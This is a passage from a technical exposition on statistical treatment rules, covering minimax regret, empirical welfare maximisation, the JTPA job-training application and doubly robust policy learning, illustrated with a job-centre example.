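Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, brought minimax regret to populations whose members differ. A **conditional empirical success rule** divides the people in an experiment into cells by their recorded characteristics, compares average outcomes with and without treatment in each cell, and gives future members of the cell whichever did better. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Manski bounded the regret of such rules at any sample size, without the normal approximation. If $N_{1x}$ people in cell $x$ got the treatment and $N_{0x}$ did not, let $v_x = 1/N_{1x} + 1/N_{0x}$. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding says that a cell with a true effect of size $d$ points the wrong way with probability at most $\exp(-2d^2/v_x)$. Multiplying by $d$ and maximising gives $d = \sqrt{v_x}/2$, and so

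$$\text{worst-case regret} \le \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-1/2} \sum_x P(x) \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{1x}} + \frac{1}{N_{0x}}}.$$

With 50 people on the course and 50 off it in every cell, the bound is 6.1 points. The normal formula gives 1.7 points, so the bound is loose, but it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

Manski used bounds like this to ask when a planner should split people more finely. Suppose a planner can treat two groups of equal size either alike or separately. Treating them alike can fall 50 points short of the best choice however large the experiment, because the course might get everyone in one group a job and make everyone in the other group lose theirs. If the planner splits them, the bound is 43 points with one treated and one untreated person in each group. By the minimax-regret standard, four people are enough to justify the split. In the working paper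 *Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations* (2003), Manski concluded that prevailing practice was too conservative in its use of personal characteristics.

Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, replaced the bounds with exact solutions, which cast doubt on that conclusion. Without characteristics, the exact rules are sensible. If outcomes are successes or failures and both arms of the experiment have the same size, the best rule picks the arm with the higher success rate and tosses a coin if they tie. If the experiment instead assigns each person by coin toss, the arms may differ in size, and the best rule compares each arm's surplus of successes over failures. Suppose three people take a course and all find work, while six of the seven who don't take it find work. The course has the higher success rate, but its surplus is 3 and the other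 arm's is 5, so the rule rejects the course.

Stoye found that when treatment can depend on people's characteristics, the exact minimax-regret rule treats each cell, or group with the same characteristics, as a separate experiment unless the planner assumes some relationship between cells. Evidence about 40-year-olds then has no bearing on 41-year-olds, since the worst case allows any difference between them. As the number of cells grows, more of them contain nobody from the experiment. If the characteristic is continuous, such as exact income, almost nobody the centre later serves will match anyone in the data. A rule that ignores the data then achieves minimax regret, and worst-case regret stays the same however large the sample. Stoye remarks that doctors would hardly want to disregard everything learned from white patients when treating Black patients, and regards Manski's tiny sample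 sizes as an approximation to this pathological result.

The planner can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to assume that outcomes do not vary too sharply between cells. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) limits how far average outcomes can differ between people with different characteristics. The best rule pools everyone if the limit is small enough and separates them if it is large enough. Both thresholds fall in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so a larger experiment justifies finer distinctions. The second way is to restrict the rules and measure regret against the best rule in the policy class, as *Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) recommends. Worst-case regret then shrinks as the sample grows, and few public bodies could use a rule of unlimited complexity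 anyway.

Hirano and Porter studied large samples. With unlimited data, any reasonable procedure gets the sign of a fixed effect right, so all of them look perfect. Hirano and Porter therefore let the effect shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample grows, which keeps the decision equally hard. Almost any well-behaved problem then comes to resemble one with a single normal estimate, and adopting the treatment when the most precise available estimate is positive minimises worst-case regret. (The formula for this regret in the 2006 version contains $\Phi(\tau^*)$, but its definition of $\tau^*$ requires $\Phi(-\tau^*)$, which gives the $0.17s$ above.) Manski's cell-by-cell rules are also optimal in this sense. This is consistent with Stoye's result because Hirano and Porter fix the number of cells, so the number of people in each one grows, while Stoye lets the cells outnumber the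 people.

### What a worst-case guarantee leaves out

Opocher observes that the states behind worst-case results are often degenerate and hard to believe. This is a strong objection to the result for the four-person experiment, which depends on a course that helps everyone in one group and harms everyone in the other. The objection is weak for the comparison with significance tests, because the worst cases there are effects of 7.5 and 14.6 points with a standard error of 10, and job programmes can easily have effects of about that size.

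A planner may also forget that the guarantee covers the procedure's average performance over the samples that might have been drawn. Opocher stresses that it gives no assurance about the recommendation from the actual sample. In group C, an average loss of 1.4 jobs means losing none in most trials and all 12 in the rest. For this reason, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, object to averaging regret itself and minimise average squared regret instead. The best procedures then treat a fraction of people that rises with the strength of the evidence, whereas under ordinary regret a tiny change in the estimate can move the whole group on or off the course.

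All this assumes that a large enough sample would reveal whether the treatment helps, which may not be true with hidden confounding. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that every procedure is then admissible in their setting. If the remaining uncertainty is wide enough, infinitely many procedures share the lowest worst-case regret, and they can recommend different actions on the same data. All of them sometimes treat only a random share of people.

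### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian planner avoids implausible worst cases by giving them little weight. Suppose past evaluations of similar courses suggest an effect of around $m$, give or take $\sigma$, so that the prior is normal with that mean and standard deviation. The planner combines the prior with the trial and adopts the course if the resulting average effect is positive, which happens when

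$$\hat\tau > -m\,\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

If similar courses have lowered employment by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the estimated gain from a trial with a standard error of 10 points must exceed 8 points. With four times as many people in the trial, the standard error halves and the threshold falls to 2 points. The threshold for a 5% test only halves, from about 16 points to 8. With a very vague prior (large $\sigma$), the threshold is close to zero, as it is under minimax regret.

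The Bayesian approach also answers the complaint about the actual sample. Manski notes that choosing the action with the highest expected welfare after seeing the data gives the same rule as choosing, before seeing the data, the rule with the highest average welfare under the prior. Hirano and Porter describe how Rajeev Dehejia applied this approach to a Californian experiment that compared a welfare-to-work programme with ordinary welfare. Dehejia fitted a model of earnings and used it to predict the range of earnings a new recipient might have under each option.

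The difficulty is agreeing on the prior. A finance ministry and a training provider may start from different beliefs, and after a small trial they could reasonably reach opposite decisions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (Ye, 2026) reduces the role of such beliefs for experiments with known assignment probabilities. It puts a Dirichlet process prior on the whole distribution of the data, which allows distributions of almost any shape. In the default form, the analyst gives each person in the sample a random weight, finds the best rule in the policy class for the reweighted sample, and repeats this many times. The results show how uncertain the achievable welfare is and which people nearly every version of the best rule would treat.

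Ye proves that the method's regret shrinks as fast as any method can guarantee. In simulations based on an experiment with subsidies for anti-malaria bednets, it did about as well as empirical welfare maximisation. Its main benefit is therefore its measure of uncertainty, which needs careful interpretation. In Ye's two applications, the median estimate of the best achievable welfare tended to exceed the estimate from empirical welfare maximisation, which already tends to be too high because it is the maximum of many noisy estimates. The default version also contains almost no outside information, so it cannot use a poor record for similar courses. When the weight on the prior falls to zero, the rule with the highest expected welfare under Ye's method is the one with the highest estimated welfare in the sample.

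## Maximising estimated welfare with experimental data

Empirical welfare maximisation (EWM) chooses a rule from the sample, without a prior. Kitagawa and Tetenov worked out its properties for experiments, where the analyst knows each participant's assignment probability. The method takes four steps.

1. Fix the policy class before looking at the outcomes.
2. Give each person in the experiment a score. For someone who got the treatment, the score is the outcome divided by the probability of getting it. For someone who did not, it is minus the outcome divided by the probability of not getting it.
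3. For each rule in the class, add up the scores of the people the rule would treat, and divide by the size of the whole sample.
4. Choose the rule with the highest result.

In symbols, the score and the estimated gain of a rule over treating nobody are

$$g_i = \frac{Y_i T_i}{e(X_i)} - \frac{Y_i (1 - T_i)}{1 - e(X_i)}, \qquad \hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(X_i)\, g_i .$$

Dividing by the assignment probability makes up for the people whose outcome with the treatment we don't observe. If 80% of a group took the course, each person who took it counts as 1.25 people. Under unconfoundedness, the average of $Y T / e(x)$ among people with characteristics $x$ is $e(x)\,E[Y(1) \mid X = x] / e(x) = E[Y(1) \mid X = x]$. The same calculation for the untreated gives their average outcome without the treatment, $E[Y(0) \mid X = x]$, so the average score equals the treatment effect $\tau(x)$.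 Weighting the job centre's old files this way corrects the misleading 13-point loss, giving 205 people in work with the course and 170 without it.

### Eight people and a coin

Suppose the job centre tosses a coin for each of eight people, four in each of two groups. The assignment probability is one half, so each outcome gets a weight of two.

| Person | Group | On the course | Found work | Score |
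|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | First | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | First | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | First | No | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | Second | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Second | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Second | No | 1 | −2 |
| 8 | Second | No | 1 | −2 |

The scores sum to 2 in the first group and −2 in the second. Treating nobody or everybody scores 0, treating only the second group scores −2, and treating only the first group scores 2, so EWM treats only the first group. Dividing its score of 2 by eight gives an estimated gain of 25 percentage points. Since the estimated share in work without the course is 75%, the centre would expect everyone to find a job under this rule.

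That forecast is not credible, because even if the course did nothing and everyone had a 75% chance of work, at least one of the two groups would have a positive sum 47% of the time. We also learn very little about a person from their score, since no course can give anyone a gain of two jobs, and only averages over many people are informative.

### Why the coding of the outcome matters

The coin rarely splits a group evenly, so EWM's decision can depend on how the outcome is coded. Suppose it puts three people in a group on the course and leaves one off. One of the three finds work, and so does the fourth person. If work is coded as 1 and no work as 0, the scores sum to $2 - 2 = 0$. If the same outcomes are coded as 2 and 1, the scores sum to $8 - 4 = 4$, so EWM treats the group. If they are coded as 0 and −1, the scores sum to −4, and EWM does not treat it.

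The error comes from using the intended probability of one half for a group in which three quarters got the course. Adding a constant to every outcome then adds more to the treated side than to the untreated side. This problem vanishes in large samples, but in small ones it lets an analyst change the rule by recoding the data. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore subtract the average outcome of the whole sample first. If half of the sample found work, the outcomes in this group become 0.5 and −0.5, the scores sum to −2 under all three codings, and the group stays off the course. In their simulations, this demeaned version never did much worse than the original and did much better when average outcomes were far from zero.

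Another fix is to divide by the share of each group that was actually treated. For a fixed set of groups, this gives the conditional empirical success rules that Manski studied, which are a special case of EWM.

### How many ways a class can split people

EWM picks the maximum of many noisy estimates, so its reliability depends on the size of the class of rules it chooses from. The relevant size is the number of ways the class can split the people in the sample into treated and untreated, since even "treat people who earned less than some amount" contains infinitely many rules. The **VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this. It is the largest number $v$ such that, for some set of $v$ people and every subset of them, some rule in the class treats that subset and no one else in the set.

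| Policy class | Example | VC dimension | A split it cannot make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in one direction | Treat people who earned less than $t$ | 1 | Only the higher earner of two people |
| Threshold in either direction | Treat people who earned less than $t$, or those who earned more | 2 | Only the middle earner of three people |
| Quadrant, either direction on two characteristics | Treat people with at most 12 years of education who earned less than $t$ | 3 | At least one split of any four people |
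| Linear score in two characteristics | Add points for education and earnings, and treat people above a cut-off | 3 | Two opposite corners of a square without the other two |
| Any combination of the job centre's four groups | Treat A, B and C | 4 | Two people in the same group |

Rules based on a linear score in $d$ characteristics have VC dimension $d + 1$, but some classes that sound modest have infinite VC dimension. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, 2018) gives the example of a scholarship whose required grade average rises with the parents' income. If each student in a group has a richer family and better grades than the one before, a rising requirement can pass just above or just below each student's grades. So for any subset of the group, some rule in the class selects exactly that subset, however large the group is.

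### What the method guarantees

Suppose outcomes lie in a range of width $M$ and assignment probabilities between $\kappa$ and $1 - \kappa$. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that, whatever the true distribution of outcomes, the average regret of EWM is at most

$$C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a fixed number. To halve this guarantee, an experiment needs four times as many people, and a class with twice the VC dimension needs twice as many people for the same guarantee. Lopsided assignment also costs something, because dividing by a small probability gives a few people very large scores.

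The argument starts with the best rule in the class, $\pi^*$, and the rule EWM picks, $\hat\pi$. Write $\hat W$ for estimated welfare. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate, $\hat W(\hat\pi) \ge \hat W(\pi^*)$, and therefore

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \le \big[W(\pi^*) - \hat W(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat W(\hat\pi) - W(\hat\pi)\big] \le 2 \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \big|\hat W(\pi) - W(\pi)\big| .$$

EWM can lose welfare only if it underestimates the welfare of the best rule or overestimates that of the rule it chooses. The estimate for any single rule has an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, like any average, but the bound depends on the largest error over all rules in the class. A class with VC dimension $v = 3$ can split 100 people into treated and untreated in at most 166,751 ways, out of about $10^{30}$ conceivable ones. The largest of $N$ estimation errors is only about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ times the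 typical one, and the number of splits grows no faster than $(n+1)^v$, which gives a bound of order $\sqrt{v \ln n / n}$. Rules that treat nearly the same people have nearly the same errors, and using this also removes the logarithm.

No method can improve on this rate. For $n \ge 16v$, Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that every procedure, even one that can choose policies outside the class, has a worst-case regret of at least about $0.03\,M\sqrt{v/n}$. Their proof uses a population with $v$ types of people whom the class can treat in any combination. For each type, the treatment either helps or harms by $\sqrt{v/n}$, with equal probability. Each type has about $n/v$ people in the sample, so the noise in its estimate is about as large as the effect, and every method gets the sign wrong fairly often, as in the worst case for a single group. When $v$ is infinite, the lower bound does not shrink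 as the sample grows, which agrees with Stoye's result for continuous characteristics.

The two bounds establish little beyond the rate at which regret shrinks. The proof leaves one constant inside $C$ unspecified, and setting it to 1 makes $C$ about 78. If a coin toss assigns treatment and the rule uses a linear score in two characteristics, the upper bound would then fall below $M$ only in an experiment with more than 73,000 people. Regret can never exceed $M$, so the bound would be uninformative in any smaller experiment. A job centre therefore can't use the formula to decide how large its trial should be. Kitagawa and Tetenov also leave open whether EWM has the lowest worst-case regret among methods with the same rate, and whether it is admissible.

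### When few people have effects near zero

The worst case is pessimistic because it gives everyone an effect that is hard to tell from zero. Kitagawa and Tetenov get a better rate by assuming that such people are rare:

$$\Pr\big(|\tau(X)| \le t\big) \le (t/\eta)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for all } t \le \eta .$$

A larger $\alpha$ means fewer people have treatment effects close to zero. If the policy class also contains the best of all possible rules, the bound on regret becomes proportional to $(v/n)^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$, and again no method can achieve a faster rate. When effects are spread smoothly around zero, $\alpha = 1$. When there is a gap around zero, $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large and the exponent approaches 1. With eight times as many people, the general bound shrinks by a factor of 2.8, the bound for smoothly spread effects by 4, and the bound for a gap by almost 8.

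In the job centre example, every group's effect is at least 2 points in one direction or the other, which leaves a gap around zero. But the gap only helps when the experiment is large enough to detect an effect of 2 points. Many programmes have no such gap because they do nothing for a sizeable share of people. Requiring the class to contain the best possible rule is also demanding when a ministry chose the allowed rules, rather than deriving them from the data.

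### Finding the best rule

With four groups, there are only 16 rules, few enough to score by hand. Finding the best linear rule on two characteristics is harder, because estimated welfare stays constant as the cut-off line moves until the line passes a person, when it jumps. Methods that climb gradually towards a maximum therefore get stuck.

Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which one maximises a sum subject to straight-line limits and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each person gets an unknown $z_i$, equal to 1 if the rule treats them and 0 if not. Let $x_i'\beta$ be the person's eligibility score and $C_i$ a number larger than that score could ever be. The programme is

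$$\max_{\beta,\, z} \sum_i g_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{x_i'\beta}{C_i} < z_i \le 1 + \frac{x_i'\beta}{C_i}, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\} .$$

Because $z_i$ can only be 0 or 1, requiring it to exceed a positive number when the eligibility score is positive makes it 1, and requiring it to stay below 1 when the score is negative makes it 0. For quadrant rules, each person has one such binary variable for each condition, plus another that equals 1 only if both conditions hold. Standard software then finds the exact best rule by ruling out whole groups of candidates without trying each one. In their applications, Kitagawa and Tetenov's formulation ran 10 to 40 times faster than an earlier one with fewer constraints.

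Another approach replaces the jump with a smooth curve, which makes the problem much easier to solve. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) proves that this approach still finds a best rule if the class contains every possible rule and nobody's effect is exactly zero. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that it cannot choose from a restricted class or respect a limit on places. A public body usually faces both restrictions.

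EWM can handle a limit on places. Suppose only a share $K$ of the population can get the treatment, and a rule makes a larger share $p(\pi)$ eligible. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that a lottery then allocates the places among the eligible, so the rule's gain is

$$V_K(\pi) = \min\{1,\, K / p(\pi)\} \cdot E[\pi(X)\,\tau(X)] .$$

With 100 places for the job centre's 400 people, $K$ is 0.25. Making groups B and C eligible yields 16 jobs, half of the possible 32, because a lottery gives places to only half of those eligible. Making only B eligible yields 20. The lottery matters because the sample gives only an estimate of how many people will be eligible. Estimating that number adds $C (M/K) \sqrt{v/n}$ to the regret bound, which makes the bound three times as large in an experiment that assigns treatment by coin toss. To find the best rule among 400 sampled people, the software solves one programme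 for each possible number of eligible people from 100 to 400.

### The job-training experiment

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied EWM to the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, an experiment with a US federal programme. Researchers randomly chose which applicants could get training, help with job search and other services for 18 months, and recorded applicants' earnings for 30 months. The May 2017 working paper uses 11,204 adults, two thirds of whom became eligible, so it weights treated people's outcomes by 1.5 and untreated people's by 3.

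The treatment is eligibility, since a public body can decide who may enrol but not who takes part. The rules use years of education and earnings in the year before the study. Kitagawa and Tetenov leave out race, sex and age, which policymakers usually cannot use. They also note that the estimates would not hold if applicants could misreport their characteristics to qualify, but officials can generally verify education and earnings. They measure welfare first by earnings alone and then by earnings minus \$774 for each eligible person, the average cost of services. The second measure gives a dollar of public money the same weight as a dollar of a participant's earnings.

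The gains below are in dollars per adult in the population, treated or not, compared with treating nobody. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Rule | Share treated, no cost | Estimated gain, no cost | Share treated, \$774 cost | Estimated gain, \$774 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | \$1,157 (\$513 to \$1,801) | 100% | \$385 (−\$259 to \$1,028) |
| EWM, quadrant rules | 93% | \$1,277 (\$519 to \$2,034) | 83% | \$687 (−\$71 to \$1,445) |
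| EWM, linear rules | 90% | \$1,408 (\$592 to \$2,225) | 90% | \$712 (−\$107 to \$1,532) |
| Linear regression, then treat if the estimated effect is positive | 100% | \$1,157 | 96% | \$466 |
| Flexible regression, then treat if the estimated effect is positive | 82% | \$1,867 | 69% | \$1,257 |

The version that Kitagawa and Tetenov published in *Econometrica* in 2018 has different numbers. Its sample is the 9,223 adults whose education and earlier earnings are on record (*Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating*, 2022). In the published results, flexible regression treats 91% of people for an estimated gain of \$1,693 when the cost is ignored, and 78% for a gain of \$996 when it is included (quoted in Chen, Chen and Gao, *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment*, 2025). These gains are \$174 and \$261 lower than in the working paper.

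Chen and colleagues also quote published gains for linear rules of \$1,180 before treatment costs, with 96% of people treated, and \$404 after costs, with 69% treated. These cannot be the gains of the best linear rules, because the first rule would still gain about \$437 after costs, more than the supposed maximum of \$404. The two published gains differ by \$776, almost exactly the cost of treating everyone, so they are probably the estimates for treating everyone.

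### Two linear rules that disagree about earnings

Linear regression and linear EWM choose from the same class of rules but use earlier earnings in opposite ways. The regression estimates that the programme helps people more if they used to earn more, while linear EWM picks a rule that counts higher earlier earnings against an applicant.

Regression fits the straight line that best matches the effect over the whole population, while EWM chooses the line that best separates people to treat from people to leave out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all applicants had low earnings and gain \$500, 45% had middling earnings and gain \$2,500, and 5% had high earnings and lose \$1,000. A line fitted to these effects slopes upwards because the two large groups are the low and middle earners, and the middle earners gain more. The line predicts a gain of about \$2,560 for the high earners,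 so the regression rule treats everyone, for an average gain of \$1,325. Excluding the high earners raises the average gain to \$1,375, and EWM finds this rule with enough data. Both methods reach the same rule if the effect follows a straight line, but if it doesn't, more data will not correct the regression rule.

The EWM rule could still be wrong about the JTPA applicants. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) reports that half of the 9,223 adults had earned \$1,600 or less in the earlier year, and the highest earner made \$63,000. The evidence for a rule that excludes high earners therefore comes from few people, and the weights give each of them a large influence on the estimate. One untreated person in the larger sample who earned \$60,000 more than the average over the 30 months would lower by \$16 the estimated gain of every rule that would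 treat them. Eight such people would outweigh the \$120 by which the best quadrant rule beats treating everyone.

*Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) studied actual participation instead of eligibility and also found a stronger case for treating people with less education and lower earlier earnings. This gives some support to the direction of the EWM rule, but it comes from the same experiment.

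### How much the table can show

The table doesn't establish whether targeting is better than treating everyone. Every EWM rule has a higher estimated gain, but the intervals are wide, and the one for linear rules, from \$592 to \$2,225, includes the \$1,157 for treating everyone. This overlap doesn't rule out a difference, because all the estimates come from the same people and their errors tend to move together. A proper comparison needs an interval for the difference between two rules. Kitagawa and Tetenov's procedure can produce one if the analyst measures gains against treating everyone instead of treating nobody, but the table does not include it. When the estimates account for the treatment cost, every interval also includes zero.

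The estimated gains also tend to be too high, and Kitagawa and Tetenov note that this bias grows with the complexity of the class, so the rows are not comparable with each other. The flexible regression has the most freedom, and leaving out 18% of people raises its estimated gain from \$1,157 to \$1,867. For that to be true, eligibility for job training would have to cost those people almost \$4,000 each on average. Some applicants may well lose earnings while they train, but an average loss that large for nearly a fifth of them is hard to believe when the average person gains more than \$1,000.

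Later work on the same data has not found clear evidence of who should be left out. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) divides the applicants by years of education, and the effect is not significant at the 5% level in eleven of the twelve groups. Its best simple rule treats everyone with at most 15 years of education. Chen and colleagues estimate that the best unrestricted rule would treat 89% of people, with an interval from 73% to 105%, so the data are consistent with treating everybody. With the cost included, the interval is 53% to 107%. These results are a weak argument against the programme, since a positive estimate is often enough reason to act, but they are a good reason to test any targeting rule on new people before turning anyone away.

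### Choosing the class itself

So far the policy class has come from outside, for instance from a law that limits eligibility to two characteristics. If the body can choose the class, it faces a trade-off. A small class may not contain any good rule, while a large one makes it easier to pick a bad rule by accident. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan write the total loss from using class $\Pi_k$, compared with the best rule in the widest class $\Pi$, as a sum of two parts:

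$$\underbrace{W^*_{\Pi} - W^*_{\Pi_k}}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{E\big[W^*_{\Pi_k} - W(\hat\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

Here $W^*$ is the welfare of the best rule in a class and $\hat\pi_k$ is the rule EWM picks from $\Pi_k$. Using the normal approximation, we can calculate both parts for the job centre. The table gives the average number of jobs lost per 400 people when half of each group takes the course in the experiment.

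| Policy class | Approximation error | Estimation error, 400 people in the trial | Total | Estimation error, 1,600 people in the trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody or nobody | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| One question, separating A and B from C and D | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Any combination of the four groups | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The simplest class of rules does best with 400 people in the trial, and the most detailed class does best with 1,600. The single question is never worth asking, because it adds noise without making it possible to leave out group D.

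A real job centre cannot fill in this table, because it does not know the true effects. Comparing estimated gains instead would always favour the richest class, because when one class contains another, the larger class's highest estimated gain is at least as large in every sample. **Penalised welfare maximisation**, Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's method, corrects for this. The analyst lists classes from simple to complex, finds the EWM rule in each, subtracts a penalty for the class's complexity from the rule's estimated welfare, and keeps the rule with the highest result. To set the penalty, the analyst can split the sample, learn each rule on one part, re-estimate its welfare on the other, and use the drop between the two estimates.

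Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove that the method behaves as if the analyst had known in advance which class strikes the best balance. The method also makes very large classes usable. For the scholarship with a rising grade requirement, the analyst can approximate the full class with requirements made of one straight piece, then two, then more, and use the penalty to choose the number of pieces. It also suits an organisation that records many characteristics and doesn't know how many to use, and it reduced regret in simulations of that problem.

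The guarantee depends on listing the classes before seeing the results. An official who tries a dozen sets of characteristics and reports only the one with the largest estimated gain has in effect searched a much larger class without applying any penalty for doing so.

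## Learning a rule from observational records

Empirical welfare maximisation divides each outcome by an assignment probability. An experimenter knows this probability, but a job centre learning from its old files has to estimate it from what its caseworkers did. With four groups, it can count the share of each group that took the course. If the files record dozens of characteristics, hardly any two people match, so the job centre needs a statistical model, which will be somewhat wrong.

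### What a wrong probability does to the weights

Take group B, where 50% of people find work with the course and 30% without it, and suppose the caseworkers sent 80% of the group. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the two chances of finding work, $e$ for the true assignment probability and $\hat e$ for the estimate. The plain weighted score then averages

$$\frac{e}{\hat e}\,\mu_1 - \frac{1-e}{1-\hat e}\,\mu_0 .$$

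With $\hat e = 0.8$ the estimated effect equals the true effect of 20 points. With $\hat e = 0.7$ it is 37 points. With $\hat e = 0.9$ it is −16 points, so the centre would turn away the group that gains most.

If the model of the caseworkers' choices has the wrong form, this bias remains however many files the centre has. If the model is flexible enough to become accurate as the number of files grows, the bias shrinks, but usually more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so does the regret bound. In *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) give the example of an estimate whose error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. The regret bound for plain weighting then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes 16 times as many people, compared with four times as many at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

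### The doubly robust score

The remedy is to predict the outcomes as well. Let $\hat m(x, 1)$ and $\hat m(x, 0)$ be a model's predictions of the outcome with and without treatment. The **doubly robust score**, which James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and a colleague proposed in 1994, is

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat m(X_i, 1) - \hat m(X_i, 0) + \frac{T_i - \hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1 - \hat e(X_i))}\,\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i, T_i)\big).$$

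The doubly robust score starts from a person's predicted treatment effect and adds a correction for the error in their predicted outcome. The correction multiplies that error, the actual outcome minus the predicted one, by $1/\hat e$ for treated people and by $-1/(1-\hat e)$ for untreated people. Plain EWM applies the same weights to the whole outcome.

In group B, the assignment probability is 0.8 and the predictions are 0.5 with treatment and 0.3 without. A treated person who found work scores $0.2 + 0.5/0.8 = 0.825$, and an untreated person who found work scores $0.2 - 0.7/0.2 = -3.3$.

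| Person | Share of the group | Plain weighting | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the course, found work | 40% | 1.25 | 0.825 |
| On the course, no work | 40% | 0 | −0.425 |
| Not on the course, found work | 6% | −5 | −3.3 |
| Not on the course, no work | 14% | 0 | 1.7 |

Both columns average 0.2, the true effect, but the doubly robust scores vary less, so plain weighting would need about 53% more people to estimate the effect as precisely. In the last row, a person who never took the course counts strongly in its favour because they did worse than the model expected of someone without it. That is a reason to think that such people need the course more than the model assumes.

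The score also removes the problem with recoding outcomes. If someone codes work as 2 and no work as 1, the predictions rise by 1 along with the outcomes, so the prediction errors stay the same.

### Why the two errors multiply

Fix a kind of person, and treat both models as given. On average, the half of the score that estimates the outcome with treatment is $\hat m_1 + (e/\hat e)(\mu_1 - \hat m_1)$. Subtracting the truth, $\mu_1$, leaves

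$$(\hat m_1 - \mu_1)\Big(1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\Big) = \frac{(\hat m_1 - \mu_1)(\hat e - e)}{\hat e}.$$

The same steps for the other half give $-(\hat m_0 - \mu_0)(\hat e - e)/(1 - \hat e)$. Taking the difference, the average error of the whole score is

$$(\hat e - e)\left[\frac{\hat m_1 - \mu_1}{\hat e} + \frac{\hat m_0 - \mu_0}{1 - \hat e}\right].$$

Every term contains an error in the assignment probability multiplied by an error in a predicted outcome. If either model is exactly right, every term is zero, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. Suppose the outcome model for group B predicts 55% with the course and 25% without. Used alone, it would put the effect at 30 points instead of 20.

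| Estimated probability (truth 0.8) | Plain weighting | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37.1 points | 30 points | 21.0 points |
| 0.8 | 20 points | 30 points | 20 points |
| 0.9 | −15.6 points | 30 points | 15.6 points |

If both models' errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 people, two errors of roughly 10 percentage points have a product of roughly 1 percentage point. One model can also be poor if the other is accurate enough to compensate.

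Zhou and colleagues describe this requirement as mild, but their own examples show that it can be demanding. When the analyst knows only that the functions are smooth, the number of characteristics must be less than twice the number of derivatives. With 28 characteristics, the functions need more than 14 derivatives. Nobody can check whether caseworkers' habits are that smooth, so in practice the analyst is hoping that only a few characteristics matter or that the relationships are simple. Neither model can correct for something the caseworkers saw but the files leave out.

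### The procedure

1. **Choose the characteristics to adjust for.** These should include whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, advise medical researchers to pin down the moment of the decision first. Anything recorded later is off limits, because the system will not have it when it makes a recommendation. Asking what the doctor knew at that moment also narrows the list of possible confounders. At the job centre the moment would be the interview with the caseworker, so the analyst should leave out the number of applications a person sent in the following month, which the course may have changed.
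2. **Choose the characteristics the rule may use.** This list can be much shorter, and it can leave out sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity, that step 1 needs.
3. **Fit the outcome model and the assignment model**, using all the characteristics from step 1. Any method that predicts well will do, and Athey and Wager suggest running several and combining them.
4. **Compute a score for each person**, and subtract the cost of treating them.
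5. **Search the policy class** for the rule whose treated people have the highest total score, as in plain EWM.

Step 3 needs **cross-fitting**, where each person's prediction comes from a model fitted without that person's outcome. The analyst divides the sample into, say, ten equal parts, fits both models on nine of them, and predicts for the tenth. After ten rounds, everyone has predictions and everyone's score enters the search. Cross-validation splits the data in a similar way, but to choose between models.

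Without this, a flexible model can memorise the data. Suppose it has memorised that one untreated person in group B found work, so it predicts a chance of 1 that this person finds work without the course. The prediction error is then 0, and the score is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ instead of −3.3. If the model does this for everyone, the correction term disappears and only the outcome model's predictions remain, errors included. The derivation above also fails, because it requires the models to be fixed before the person's outcome is observed.

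Cross-fitting does not remove EWM's other bias: the winning rule's estimated welfare is still too high on average.

### What Athey and Wager proved

In the paper that *Econometrica* published in 2021, Athey and Wager show that this procedure recovers the speed that EWM has in experiments. In large samples, and apart from a factor that is usually 1, its average regret is at most

$$60\,\sqrt{\frac{v\,S^*}{n}},$$

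where $v$ is the VC dimension of the policy class and $S^*$ measures how much the scores vary. When effects are small, $S^*$ is close to

$$E\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{e(X)\,(1 - e(X))}\right],$$

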